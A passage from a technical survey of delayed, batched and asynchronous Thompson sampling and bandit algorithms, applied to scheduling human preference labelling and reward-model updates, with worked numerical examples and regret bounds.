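For a small, fixed set of responses, the queueing method can fill part of this gap. Joulani and colleagues' theorem also applies when the answer doesn't reveal the reward, so each pair of responses can be treated as an arm with its own queue. Wu and Liu's double Thompson sampling would then keep its usual bound, plus a term for delay. Ten responses would require 45 queues. The bound doesn't cover double Thompson sampling that keeps running on an outdated posterior, which is what a language-model project would normally use.

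### When late answers differ from early ones

The guarantees so far assume that how long an answer takes is unrelated to what the answer is, which may be false for human raters. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) cites psychological research showing that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that response times often correlate with the score gaps that models learn from choices alone.

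The standard explanation of response times is the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two thresholds. The evidence usually reaches a threshold sooner when the preference is strong. In the simplest version, where evidence starts midway between the thresholds, response time has the same distribution whichever answer the rater gives. Easy queries are then overrepresented among early answers, but the early answers to any particular query are still a fair sample. The reward model will be least certain about close comparisons, and its posterior can represent that uncertainty correctly.

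The problem is more serious when raters disagree and those on one side answer faster. Suppose 60 of 100 raters slightly prefer response A, while the other 40 strongly prefer B because they have noticed an error in A. By the next update, half of those who prefer A have answered, compared with 90% of those who prefer B. That gives 30 votes for A and 36 for B, so B appears to win.

Thompson sampling has no built-in protection against this. With a flat prior on A's win rate, the posterior gives a 23% chance that most raters prefer A. With ten times as many raters and the same pattern, that chance falls to 1%, so more data makes the algorithm more confident in the wrong answer. The missing votes correct the mistake if they arrive later, but it is permanent if those raters have skipped the query.

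It is unclear how often this happens in labelling projects. Raters usually think about a query for seconds or minutes, while most of a multi-day delay comes from scheduling and processing. Response speed matters more if a project updates continuously, closes a batch before everyone has answered, or lets raters skip difficult queries. Waiting for every answer removes the bias if they all eventually arrive.

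Weighting by a single arrival probability, as Wang and colleagues do, would not fix the example, because dividing both counts by the overall arrival rate of 66% leaves B ahead. Dividing A's votes by 0.5 and B's by 0.9 recovers the true counts of 60 and 40, but a project would seldom know those two rates. Yi and colleagues say their analysis can allow delays that vary between pairs of arms. That handles difficult queries, but not a delay that depends on which response wins.

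Lancewicki and colleagues do allow delay to depend on the reward. Their algorithm widens its confidence bounds to cover whatever the missing answers might be. In the example, 34 votes are missing, so A's final share could be anywhere from 30% to 64%, and the algorithm would not yet rule out A. This caution means that delay adds more to the regret bound. When delay is unrelated to reward, the regret bound can use the median delay, but here it uses the time by which a fraction 1 − Δ/4 of answers have arrived, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best arm and any other. If that gap is 0.2, the relevant delay is the time it takes for 95% of answers to arrive, and if it is 0.05, the time for almost 99%.

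Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, fills in every missing reward with the best possible value, so an arm with many missing answers remains a candidate until enough poor results arrive to rule it out. The regret bound depends on how quickly answers about the worse arms arrive, and it holds even if answers about the best arm never arrive. The algorithm is related to UCB and does not use posterior sampling.

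No algorithm can reliably find the better arm if too many answers are missing. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) gives an extreme example in which only successes produce a report. An arm that always succeeds but whose reports never arrive is then indistinguishable from an arm that always fails. Han proves that far less missing data can have a similar effect. Suppose 1/8 of each arm's answers never arrive, and the answers that do arrive look the same for both arms. In one situation, the missing answers are all successes for the first arm and all failures for the second, so the first arm is better by 1/8. In the other, the arms are swapped. An algorithm receives the same data in both situations, so in at least one of them it must choose the worse arm at least half the time on average. Its regret there grows in proportion to the number of plays, because further plays do not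 reveal the missing answers.

Response times can also be useful data. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) fits a reward model to both the choices and the time they took, using a loss function designed so that small errors in modelling the times don't bias the learned rewards. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* finds that response times help most when preferences are strong. When nearly everyone picks the same response, the speed of their answers can show how strongly they prefer it, which is barely visible from the choices alone.

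## How few updates are enough

Some teams can choose when to close a batch and retrain their reward model. For bandits with a fixed set of arms, about 20 updates can achieve nearly as little regret as a million, provided the early batches are short and the later ones long.

### The batched bandit problem

*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of the batched bandit problem. An algorithm makes T plays in M batches. With one batch, it must plan every play in advance, while with T batches it faces the ordinary bandit problem. It can fix the end points of the batches beforehand or choose each end point after seeing the results so far.

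The number of batches needed depends on the kind of regret bound. A gap-dependent bound holds the arms' success rates fixed as T grows. Without batching, the best algorithms have gap-dependent regret of order (K log T)/Δ, where K is the number of arms and Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best. A worst-case bound must cover the gaps that cause the most regret at each value of T, and the best possible order is √(KT). These gaps are about √(K/T), because smaller gaps add little regret per play and algorithms detect larger ones sooner.

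Gao and colleagues' algorithm uses successive elimination, but drops arms only at the end of a batch. In the last batch, it plays only the arm with the best average. Leaving out logarithms, its regret with M batches is at most of order

- √K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))) in the worst case
- K × T^(1/M) / Δ for fixed gaps.

As M grows, the exponent in the first bound approaches 1/2 and the factor T^(1/M) in the second approaches 1. For a million plays, the following table shows how many times larger each bound is than this limit:

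| Batches | Worst-case bound | Gap-dependent bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 4 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 2 |

About log log T batches are therefore enough for the worst-case bound, and about log T for the gap-dependent one. For a million plays, using base-2 logarithms, these are a little over 4 and about 20.

Gao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can manage with many fewer batches. Any algorithm needs at least on the order of log log T batches for worst-case regret and log T / log log T for gap-dependent regret. The second bound comes from the factor T^(1/M), which equals log T when M = log T / log log T. A loss of that size is acceptable because these comparisons ignore logarithmic factors, but with far fewer batches the loss is larger. The bounds describe how the requirement grows with T but leave out constants, so they don't give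 an exact minimum for a particular project.

Both requirements hold even if the algorithm can adjust the batches as it goes, but adjusting them can reduce regret when some arms are much worse than others. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) replaces K/Δ in the bound with the sum of 1/Δᵢ over every arm except the best, where Δᵢ is the gap between arm i and the best arm. Suppose the best of ten arms always succeeds, the second succeeds 90% of the time and the other eight always fail. K/Δ is then 100, while the sum is 18.

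All these algorithms keep statistics on every arm from one batch to the next. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an algorithm with only W bits of memory needs at least on the order of K/W batches to achieve near-optimal worst-case regret. Labelling projects rarely face this limit because they can store every answer.

### Why batches can grow

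Gao and colleagues' worst-case schedule divides a million plays into three batches, with updates after about 2,700 and 139,000 plays. The last batch is about 320 times as long as the first.

A rough calculation that ignores logarithms and the number of arms shows why this works. The first 2,700 plays add at most 2,700 to regret, even if every one is wrong. They also let the algorithm detect any gap larger than about 1/√2,700, or 0.019. Any arm still in use is at most that much worse than the best, so the next 136,000 plays add at most about 2,600. By then, the algorithm can detect gaps of about 0.0027, so the remaining 861,000 plays add at most about 2,300. Each batch adds a similar amount of regret because mistakes become smaller as batches become longer.

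Gap-dependent regret needs more batches because the gap between arms stays fixed as the number of plays grows. If two arms differ by 0.2, a sequential algorithm can tell them apart after a few hundred plays, but this schedule waits for 2,700. A better schedule for fixed gaps multiplies the total number of plays by the same factor, T^(1/M), at each update. If an algorithm needs n plays to recognise a poor arm, the next update then comes after at most n × T^(1/M) plays. With 20 batches and a million plays, the factor is about 2, so waiting for the update at most roughly doubles the number of plays.

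Some projects can't choose when their batches arrive. A crowdsourcing platform, for example, may return checked annotations at unpredictable times. Qiao and Wu (2026) study batches imposed from outside in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*. They measure difficulty by α, the largest ratio of a batch's length to the number of observations before it. Their elimination algorithm has a worst-case regret bound that grows with √α and a gap-dependent bound that grows with α². They also construct a case in which every algorithm's gap-dependent regret grows at least as fast as α^(3/2).

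If α stays below a constant, both bounds match those without batching, up to logarithmic factors. A batch of 4,400 labels is therefore large after 4,400 earlier labels but small after 100,000. A project that keeps its batch size fixed eventually updates more often than these bounds require.

### Batch Thompson Sampling

Karbasi, Mirrokni and Shadravan applied growing batches to Thompson sampling. Their algorithm, Batch Thompson Sampling, uses the number of times it has played each arm to decide when to update:

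1. Give each arm a prior and set its count to zero.
2. For each arm, draw a value from the posterior as it stood at the last update. Choose the arm with the largest value and add one to its count.
3. If that count has not just reached a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), return to step 2 without using any new results.
4. If it has, close the batch, collect all its results, update the posterior and return to step 2.

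In the earlier example, arm A has 20 plays and arm B has 5. Their next powers of two are 32 and 8, so the batch closes after 12 more plays of A or 3 more of B, whichever comes first. It can last at most 14 plays. Thompson sampling chooses B about 22% of the time here, so B has a 62% chance of closing the batch.

The rule for closing a batch depends only on which arms the algorithm has chosen, not on the results. The algorithm can therefore draw a whole batch before anyone answers a query, and a project can send all its queries at once.

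Once an arm has been played, its count can at most double within a batch, so the posterior always includes at least half of that arm's plays. Fixed-size batches don't guarantee this. In the example, a batch of 1,000 would play B about 220 times based on five results.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that regret stays of the same order as in sequential Thompson sampling. For fixed gaps, it grows with log T and depends on the gaps as it does in the sequential case. In the worst case with N arms, it is of order √(NT ln T) with Beta priors and √(NT ln N) with Gaussian priors. A variant that caps unusually high samples reduces this to √(NT).

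The number of batches is at most of order N log T, since each arm's play count can pass about log₂ T powers of two. If ten arms split 100,000 plays evenly, each arm gets 10,000 plays and closes 14 batches, for a total of 140. If nine weak arms get 500 plays each and the best arm gets the rest, the total falls to 98.

Karbasi and colleagues describe this as almost the minimum, because log T is close to the lower bound of log T / log log T. That comparison leaves out the number of arms, N. Gao and colleagues' elimination algorithm needs about log T batches whether there are two arms or ten, while the number of batches for Batch Thompson Sampling grows in proportion to N. Karbasi and colleagues' simulations show this linear growth.

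The method also extends to linear contextual bandits, where each arm has d features that can change at every step and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm draws a set of weights from the posterior and plays the arm with the highest predicted reward. It still closes a batch when an arm's count reaches a power of two, so it needs at most on the order of N log T batches.

Its regret bound is of order d^(3/2)√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. UCB rules have a bound of order d√T, which is ten times smaller with 100 features. Sequential Thompson sampling has the same d^(3/2) bound, so batching does not cause this difference. Other linear methods need far fewer updates. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026) cites several that achieve optimal regret with about log log T updates if the contexts are drawn independently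 from one distribution.

### Growing batches against equal ones

Suppose an algorithm divides a million plays of two arms into 20 equal batches, and the arms succeed 60% and 40% of the time. It has no data for the first 50,000 plays, so about half go to the worse arm, which loses about 25,000 × 0.2 = 5,000 successes compared with always playing the better arm. If the algorithm instead updates each time the total number of plays doubles, it has updated ten times by play 1,024. Even if it had chosen the worse arm every time up to then, it would have lost only about 205 successes.

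Karbasi and colleagues tested this difference by running ordinary Thompson sampling with equal-sized batches. In a simulation with ten arms, where each play either succeeded or failed, Batch Thompson Sampling had practically the same regret as sequential Thompson sampling. Ordinary Thompson sampling with the same number of equal batches had higher regret, and in the first few hundred plays it did worse than even a sequential UCB rule. Using four times as many equal batches did not close the gap in a run of 1,000 plays.

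The same pattern held with 50 arms and a million plays. But equal batches did only slightly worse on film-rating data with 20 features and 100,000 plays. This is a single dataset, but it is closer to preference collection than the other tests because the algorithm can generalize from features.

Equal batches do less harm when there are many of them. Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021), in *Asymptotic Performance of Thompson Sampling in the Batched Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that unmodified Thompson sampling keeps the same long-run regret if batches grow slowly enough. After t plays, the next batch can contain at most about t^c plays, for some fixed c below 1. With c = 0.9, a batch that starts after 10,000 plays can contain about 4,000. Batches of any constant size meet this condition, but batches that each double the total number of plays do not.

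The theorem describes regret as the number of plays goes to infinity, so it doesn't limit the early losses in the example above. But it covers batch lengths chosen by an adversary, so a project with an irregular schedule could use ordinary Thompson sampling as long as no late batch is too large compared with the data already collected.

The same paper sets the length of each batch to one divided by the second-highest chance of being chosen among the arms. If three arms have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, the next batch has three plays. Once the second-highest chance falls to 1%, a batch has 100 plays. In the long run, the number of batches is at most of order log T, where T is the total number of plays, but the constant can be large. For two arms with a gap of 0.2 and 100,000 plays, the bound is about 580 batches, compared with at most 33 closings under the power-of-two rule.

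### Counting cycles instead of plays

Under the power-of-two rule, the best arm keeps triggering updates even when little uncertainty about it remains. *Batched Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2021) avoids most of these updates by counting cycles instead of plays. A cycle lasts until the algorithm has chosen two different arms. If it chooses arms 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, the first cycle is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 3. The third begins with 2, 2 and is still open.

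At the start of each batch, the algorithm sets a limit for each arm by multiplying the number of cycles the arm has appeared in by a growth factor greater than 1 and rounding up. An arm that hasn't appeared yet gets a limit of one. The batch ends after the first cycle in which any arm reaches its limit.

Cycles become longer as the algorithm learns. If two arms are equally likely to be played, a cycle lasts three plays on average. If the worse arm's chance of being played falls to 1%, a cycle lasts about 100 plays. A long run of the best arm counts as part of one cycle and doesn't trigger an update. With two arms and a growth factor of 2, the total number of cycles doubles with each batch after the first. If the worse arm appears in 300 cycles over 100,000 plays, the algorithm needs about ten batches, whereas under the power-of-two rule the best arm alone would close 17 batches.

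For K arms, T plays and growth factor g, the number of batches can never exceed

1 + K + K log_g(T/K).

With ten arms, 100,000 plays and a growth factor of 2, this is 1 + 10 + 10 × 13.3, or about 144. That is close to the worst case for the power-of-two rule, but the average number is much lower in the long run, at most of order K log log T for fixed gaps. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' lower bound, which lets the gaps vary with T.

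The algorithm draws each arm's value from a normal distribution whose variance is σ² divided by one more than the number of results used for that arm, so a larger σ² means more exploration. The regret guarantee also requires the growth factor to be at most 1.25σ², and its proof assumes that σ² is at least 1. Doubling with ten arms therefore requires σ² to be at least 1.6. If σ² is 1, the growth factor can be at most 1.25, and the limit on the number of batches rises from 144 to about 424.

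The two-arm case is an exception. Both arms appear in every cycle, so their counts are always equal. Kalkanlı and Özgür give a separate proof for this case, with a growth factor of 2 and σ² = 1.

When the conditions hold, gap-dependent regret is at most of order gσ² times the sum of (log T)/Δᵢ over the worse arms, and worst-case regret is at most of order σ√(gKT log T). Faster growth means fewer updates but weakens both guarantees. To simplify the proof, the algorithm discards every result except the first and last in each cycle. In practice, it can use all of them, as Kalkanlı and Özgür did in their experiments.

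Those experiments used two or five arms, 100,000 plays and σ² = 1. The batched versions nearly matched sequential Thompson sampling with roughly 100 batches or fewer. The smallest growth factor, 1.00001, closed a batch after every cycle and in one setting used 15 batches. Growth factors of 1.5 and 2 slightly increased regret. The batched versions also worked with five arms, where σ² is too small for the theorem to apply, so the theorem's condition on σ² may be stricter than necessary.

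Karpov and Zhang's *Batched Thompson Sampling for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gets closer to the minimum number of batches, although its proofs cover only two arms. At each update, its algorithm calculates every arm's chance of being best and divides the next batch in proportion to those chances. If three arms have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, they get exactly 60, 30 and 10 plays in a batch of 100. The algorithm also drops any arm whose chance is less than a hundredth of the leader's.

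One version uses log T batches and has regret of order (log T)/Δ. The other lets batches grow faster, so it uses only log log T of them, and has worst-case regret of order √(T ln T). In experiments with two, ten and 588 arms, the first version did about as well as sequential Thompson sampling or slightly better. It also had slightly lower regret than Karbasi and colleagues' algorithm and used far fewer batches. The second version used even fewer batches but had higher regret than the first.

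### Batched dueling bandits

Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022) prove in *Batched Dueling Bandits* that few updates are also enough for dueling bandits. When one arm beats all the others, their regret bound with B batches is of order K² T^(1/B) (log T)/Δ, where Δ is now the smallest amount by which the best arm's probability of beating another arm exceeds one half. About log T batches are again enough to remove most of the loss from batching.

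They also prove a lower bound of order K T^(1/B) / (B²Δ). The upper bound is larger by a factor of about K, but they nearly close this gap when win rates follow a consistent ranking, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Their algorithms compare the remaining arms in bulk and eliminate the losers instead of sampling from a posterior, so the bounds don't apply to double Thompson sampling.

A project could combine double Thompson sampling with the power-of-two rule by applying the rule to each pair's comparison count. Ten responses form 45 pairs. If 100,000 comparisons were spread evenly over them, each pair's count would reach 12 powers of two, for a total of 540 batches. But Wu and Liu's regret bound assumes an update after every comparison, so this combination would need a new proof.

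### A doubling schedule for a million labels

Suppose a language-model project collects 1,000 labels in its first round and doubles its total in each later round. It has 1,024,000 labels after eleven rounds. If it updated after every 32 comparisons, as Dwaracherla and colleagues did, it would need about 31,000 updates to reach a million. A new round of labelling and training can take a month, so that many updates would be impractical.

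The opening round is a small risk because it contains only about 0.1% of the labels, so even a poor choice of queries there would waste little. It does make Qiao and Wu's bounds very loose, because their measure treats the first batch as if only one observation came before it, and a first round of 1,000 labels therefore gives α = 1,000. In every later round, the number of new labels equals the number already collected, so the ratio is 1.

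The later rounds are harder to justify, because the theorems for batched Thompson sampling either depend on the number of arms or assume linear features. If every response in Asghari and colleagues' experiments is an arm, 200,000 prompts with sixteen responses each give 3.2 million arms, and none appears in more than one query. The power-of-two rule closes a batch whenever an arm's count reaches one, so it would update after every query.

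A linear model can learn about a new response from old ones with similar features, but it may still need many updates. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* cites a well-known older method that makes on the order of d log T updates. With d = 4,096 features and T = 1 million labels, this is about 57,000, ignoring constants. Methods that need only log log T updates avoid this, but they assume that the features stay fixed, and training a neural reward model changes the features as well as the weights.

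Some batching results go beyond linear models. *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) presents a contextual bandit algorithm that makes each batch twice as long as the last and refits its predictions once per batch, so it makes on the order of log T updates. It can use a general regression method for the predictions. *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (2024) finds that a nearly constant number of updates is enough when rewards vary smoothly with the context. These results suggest that rare updates can work with flexible models, but both algorithms learn from direct rewards instead of comparisons, and neither uses Thompson sampling.

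Theory that combines Thompson sampling with human preferences has the opposite limitation. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, study an algorithm that compares two sequences of actions in each episode. For a broad class of models, they prove a regret bound that grows with √T, multiplied by factors for episode length and the complexity of the model class. Their posterior after t episodes includes all t comparisons, so a million labels would mean a million updates. They do not analyse what happens when the posterior is missing recent comparisons.

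Long batches late in a run do little harm in a bandit problem because most of their plays go to an arm already known to be good, and the algorithm has little left to learn. But a team that pays raters wants to learn something from every query. In the doubling schedule, the last round contains 512,000 labels, half of the total, and the team chooses all the queries for that round without using any of its answers. This could have little effect on cumulative regret and still waste a large part of the labelling budget. Only experiments that vary the update frequency on language models can measure how much is wasted.

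The chat model also changes between rounds, as it did in Nie and colleagues' project. Half a million labels on one version's responses may be less useful for the next version. The theorems for fixed arms don't cover this change.

Esfandiari and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which rewards can change arbitrarily. They prove that regret is at least of order T/B, where T is the number of plays and B is the number of batches. With ten arms and a million plays, an algorithm would need at least on the order of 316 batches to match the best sequential regret, far more than the 11 in the doubling schedule. Chat models change much less erratically, so the number a project needs probably lies between these two figures. Letting batches keep growing is harder to justify when responses change faster.

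## Waiting for every rater or sending the next query at once

When a project sends queries in rounds, raters who finish early can either wait for the others or get a new query immediately. Under synchronous dispatch they wait, so this is batching with one query for each of M raters. Under asynchronous dispatch, the project updates the posterior as soon as any rater answers and sends that rater a new query straight away.

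Kandasamy and colleagues analysed Thompson sampling under both arrangements. They found that waiting for every rater (synchronous) performs slightly better when the number of answers is limited, while sending the next query at once (asynchronous) performs better when time is limited.

### The two procedures

Their task is to find the highest point of an unknown function f from noisy measurements. The prior over f is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated, so a measurement at one point also gives information about similar points.

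With raters in place of the paper's "workers", the asynchronous procedure, asyTS, runs as follows:

1. Start with the prior and no data.
2. Wait for one rater to finish.
3. Add that rater's query and answer to the data.
4. Compute the posterior from all the answers received so far.
5. Draw one function from the posterior and find its highest point.
6. Send that point to the free rater and go back to step 2.

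For the first M queries there is nothing to wait for, so the algorithm skips steps 2 to 4 and draws from the prior.

The synchronous procedure, synTS, differs in who it waits for and how many functions it draws:

1. Start with the prior and no data.
2. Wait for all M raters to finish.
3. Add their M queries and answers to the data.
4. Compute the posterior.
5. Draw M functions independently and find the highest point of each.
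6. Send one point to each rater and go back to step 2.

Neither procedure takes account of the queries in flight.

### How much the queries in flight could reveal

The main result bounds expected simple regret, here the gap between the maximum of f and its value at the best point queried so far. After n answers, and leaving out constants, the bounds are

- sequential Thompson sampling: √(Ψₙ log n / n)
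- synTS and asyTS: √(ξ_M Ψₙ log n / n).

Ψₙ is the largest information gain possible from n queries. ξ_M equals e^(2I), where I is the largest information gain, in nats, that up to M − 1 pending queries could add to the answers already received.

This factor enters the proof through the posterior's standard deviation. Given the answers so far, the sampled point has the same distribution as the true best point, so a query's expected regret is at most roughly the standard deviation at the sampled point times a slowly growing term. In a parallel run, some answers are missing, so that standard deviation is larger than it would be if they had arrived. Desautels and colleagues had proved that missing answers can inflate it by a factor of at most e^I, which is √ξ_M.

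Suppose the only unknown is how much raters value longer responses. The prior variance is 1, and each answer measures this value with a noise variance of 1. With 99 queries pending and no answers yet, ξ_M is 1 + 99 = 100, so the regret bound is ten times the sequential one. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, so a sequential algorithm would get the same guarantee with a hundredth of the queries. If 100 earlier answers had already arrived, the posterior variance would be 1/101 and ξ_M would be 1 + 99/101, or about 1.98, so the bound would be about 1.4 times the sequential one.

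An initial phase of widely spread queries has the same effect on more complicated functions. The algorithm chooses each query at the point with the largest variance, given the queries before it. The variance of a Gaussian process depends on where the queries are, not on the answers, so a project can plan the whole phase in advance and send the queries out in parallel.

The phase takes at most on the order of M queries, multiplied by powers of log M. *On Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2019) gives a lower estimate of roughly Ψ_M, which grows more slowly than M. These queries are chosen without regard to which points look promising, and they add a term to the regret bound that is proportional to the length of the phase divided by n and shrinks as answers accumulate.

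After the phase, a constant that doesn't depend on M replaces the factor, but this constant can be enormous. For Matérn kernels, which allow fairly rough functions, the constant is e, or about 2.7. For the squared exponential kernel, which assumes very smooth functions, it is exp((2d/e)^d) in d dimensions, which is 2.1 in one dimension, 8.7 in two, about 47,000 in three and more than 10^290 in five.

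Kandasamy and colleagues started their experiments with random points instead of this phase, because the phase requires knowing the kernel before collecting any data. They conjectured that Thompson sampling doesn't need the phase.

### Later bounds

In *Diversified Sampling for Batched Bayesian Optimization with Determinantal Point Processes*, Nava, Mutný and Krause (2021) proved a bound on simple regret for synchronous Thompson sampling without the initial phase, but the bound still contains a multiplier that grows with the batch size.

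Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, removed both the phase and the multiplier. Assuming that Q earlier queries are always unanswered, they prove that at most 6QΨ_T + Q of the T queries are made at points where the outdated variance is at least 1/Q of the noise variance. The proof assumes the worst possible regret for each of these queries. For the rest, the usual sequential argument works without a penalty for the missing answers.

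Delay adds a term to the bound, as it did in Joulani and colleagues' result for separate arms. With a one-dimensional squared exponential kernel, a million queries and Q = 100, the earlier bound for this algorithm is about 6.7 times the sequential one, ignoring constants. The new bound is only about 0.3% larger than the sequential one. Some loss is unavoidable because the first Q queries go out before any answer can guide them.

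This result assumes a fixed function of limited complexity, and the algorithm samples from a posterior with deliberately enlarged variance. Takeno and Iwazaki leave to future work the corresponding improvement for functions drawn from the prior, the setting Kandasamy and colleagues study. In Takeno and Iwazaki's simulations on a grid of 1,000 points, having up to 32 queries awaiting feedback at once increased cumulative regret only mildly.

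Some bounds for models closer to those used in language-model projects still include the multiplier. *Sample-Then-Optimize Batch Neural Thompson Sampling* (2022) uses neural networks, and *Surrogate modeling for Bayesian optimization beyond a single Gaussian process* (2022) samples from an ensemble of Gaussian processes.

All these results assume that every answer goes into one shared dataset. In *Distributed Thompson sampling under constrained communication*, Zerefa, Ren and colleagues (2024) study agents that each keep their own posterior and exchange data only with their neighbours. Their bound on average regret grows with the square root of the number of groups needed to cover the network, where the members of each group all share data with each other. If 100 agents form four separate groups of 25, the bound is about twice as large as with full sharing, apart from the factor for queries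 in flight. A labelling project could face this loss if it hired four annotation companies and fitted a separate reward model to each company's answers.

### When time is the budget

Suppose 100 raters have exponentially distributed response times with a mean of 1 time unit. The slowest is expected to take 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2 time units. A synchronous batch of 100 therefore takes about 5.2 time units, and the average rater is idle for 81% of that time. Asynchronous dispatch keeps all 100 raters busy and collects about 519 answers in the same period.

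Most of the delay comes from a few raters. The first 90 answers take about 2.3 time units, and the last ten take another 2.9. A project that closed each batch after 90 answers would collect about 40 answers per time unit instead of 19. But discarding the unfinished queries could introduce bias if slow answers differ from fast ones. A synchronous batch needs some cut-off anyway, because one rater who never replied would hold it up forever.

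The gap depends on how much response times vary. Kandasamy and colleagues cover three distributions, each shown here with a mean of 1. A half-normal distribution is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero.

| Response times | Average wait for the slowest of M raters | Wait when M = 100 | Asynchronous answers in that time, long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 2 | 2M/(M + 1) | 1.98 | 198 |
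| Half-normal | Grows with √log M | About 3.4 | About 340 |
| Exponential | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M | 5.19 | 519 |

For each distribution, their theorem gives the sequential regret bound with n replaced by the expected number of answers by time T. If the mean response time is θ, that number is T/θ for sequential Thompson sampling and MT/θ for asyTS. For synTS, it is MT divided by the average wait for the slowest rater. The theorem holds for large enough T and assumes that the initial phase has made ξ_M constant.

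The ranking reverses because the bounds shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers. In the exponential case, asyTS gets 5.19 times as many answers as synTS, which makes its bound about 2.3 times smaller. Missing information offsets much less than this, since both methods can lack up to M − 1 answers and so share the same ξ_M. These figures compare upper bounds, so actual regret could differ by less.

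The experiments mostly match the theory. On the Park1 test function, sequential Thompson sampling had the lowest regret for a given number of measurements, and synTS did slightly better than asyTS. When Kandasamy and colleagues measured regret against simulated time on several functions, asyTS beat synTS and was usually the best of the methods they compared. Its lead grew with the number of workers, especially above 20.

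They also tuned an image classifier on four graphics processors for two hours, repeating the experiment nine times. Training one version took between 4 and 16 minutes. Synchronous Thompson sampling (synTS) tried 56 to 68 versions per run, and asyTS tried 80 to 88. After full training, the best version synTS found classified 77.2% of test images correctly on average, compared with about 80% for asyTS. Asynchronous random search reached 76.1%, coming within about one percentage point of synTS by trying more versions (93 to 105).

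When time is very short, there may not be enough of it to find the best option. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization Using Satisficing Thompson Sampling for Time-Sensitive Black-Box Optimization* (Song and Jiang, 2023) describes a method that looks for a good enough option, which takes less information to identify. In simulations of fast battery charging, the method outperformed ordinary parallel Thompson sampling both when it waited for every result and when it sent the next query at once.

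### From Gaussian processes to reward models

Kandasamy and colleagues assume that response times are unrelated to f and that all raters are equally fast on average. Neither assumption is likely to hold in preference collection, where long responses take longer to read and some people work faster than others. Suppose half the raters take one minute per query and half take two. Synchronous dispatch gets the same number of answers from each half, but asynchronous dispatch gets two-thirds of its answers from the fast half. If the fast raters tend to prefer shorter responses, the reward model will tend to score shorter responses higher. A project can prevent this by capping the number of answers per rater or giving less weight to the fastest raters' answers.

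The Gaussian process model differs more from preference feedback. A rater chooses between two responses, and under the Bradley-Terry model that choice is more informative when the responses' scores are close. The remaining uncertainty then depends on the raters' answers, so a project team can't plan the initial phase entirely in advance.

The bounds are also very weak for models with many unknowns. In the example with one unknown, ξ_M is about 1.06 if 60,000 answers are missing and a million have arrived. With 4,096 unrelated unknowns and the answers spread evenly among them, it is about 1.06^4,096, which exceeds 10^100. Takeno and Iwazaki's added term doesn't solve this. For a linear model with 4,096 features, a million queries and only 99 of them in flight, their limit on the number of badly informed steps is about 6.7 million if the noise variance equals the prior variance. Parallel Thompson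 sampling may still work well on such models, but these theorems don't guarantee it.

Updating after every answer is the hardest assumption to meet. If 100 raters take a minute each on average, an answer arrives every 0.6 seconds, while refitting a large reward model can take hours. In *Standard Acquisition Is Sufficient for Asynchronous Bayesian Optimization*, Riegler, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) ran an ordinary UCB rule asynchronously, without randomness or any adjustment for pending queries. It rarely chose points close to the pending ones, because updating after each answer changed the scores before the next choice. They also proved a simple-regret bound for this rule of the same form as the one for asyTS.

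In their experiments, standard deterministic rules matched or beat methods designed for parallel work, and Thompson sampling made little progress on the highest-dimensional test functions. This conflicts with Kandasamy and colleagues' results, where asyTS usually did best, so Thompson sampling's advantage seems to depend on the problem. But if a project refits its model only once every thousand answers, a UCB rule could again pick the same query repeatedly between updates, and the randomness of Thompson sampling would matter more.

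Rare updates also shrink the advantage of asynchronous dispatch. The fivefold gap in the exponential example arises because each rater gets only one query per batch. Anthropic's 2022 project collected about 4,400 comparisons per update. If 100 raters shared a queue of that many queries, they would all stay busy until it was empty. The batch would take about 48 time units, compared with 44 if nobody were idle, so waiting for the slowest rater would add only about 10%.

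Training time then matters much more. Suppose refitting takes five hours and 100 raters together answer 6,000 queries an hour. If they work for five hours and stop while the model trains, the project collects 30,000 answers every ten hours. If they keep answering queries sampled from the old posterior during training, it collects 60,000. But each new model then lacks the latest 30,000 answers when it goes into use, and almost 60,000 by the time the next one replaces it. If the raters stop during training, the model in use never lacks more than 30,000.

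## Coordinating concurrent agents with fixed random seeds

In concurrent reinforcement learning, a team of agents acts in an environment defined by its states, the actions available in each state, and the rewards and next states that follow from each action. An agent that draws a new sample at every step may keep undoing its own moves.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy proposed seed sampling. Each agent draws its random numbers once and combines them with the latest posterior every time it acts.

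### Adaptivity, commitment and diversity

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy argue that a team needs three properties to explore efficiently:

- **Adaptivity:** agents use new information as soon as it arrives.
- **Commitment:** an agent that sets out to test something over several steps keeps going unless the evidence changes.
- **Diversity:** different agents investigate different things.

In standard single-agent Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment from the posterior at the start of an episode and acts as if it were the true one until the episode ends. If every agent in a team does this independently, the agents follow different plans and stick to them, but they ignore whatever their teammates discover during the episode.

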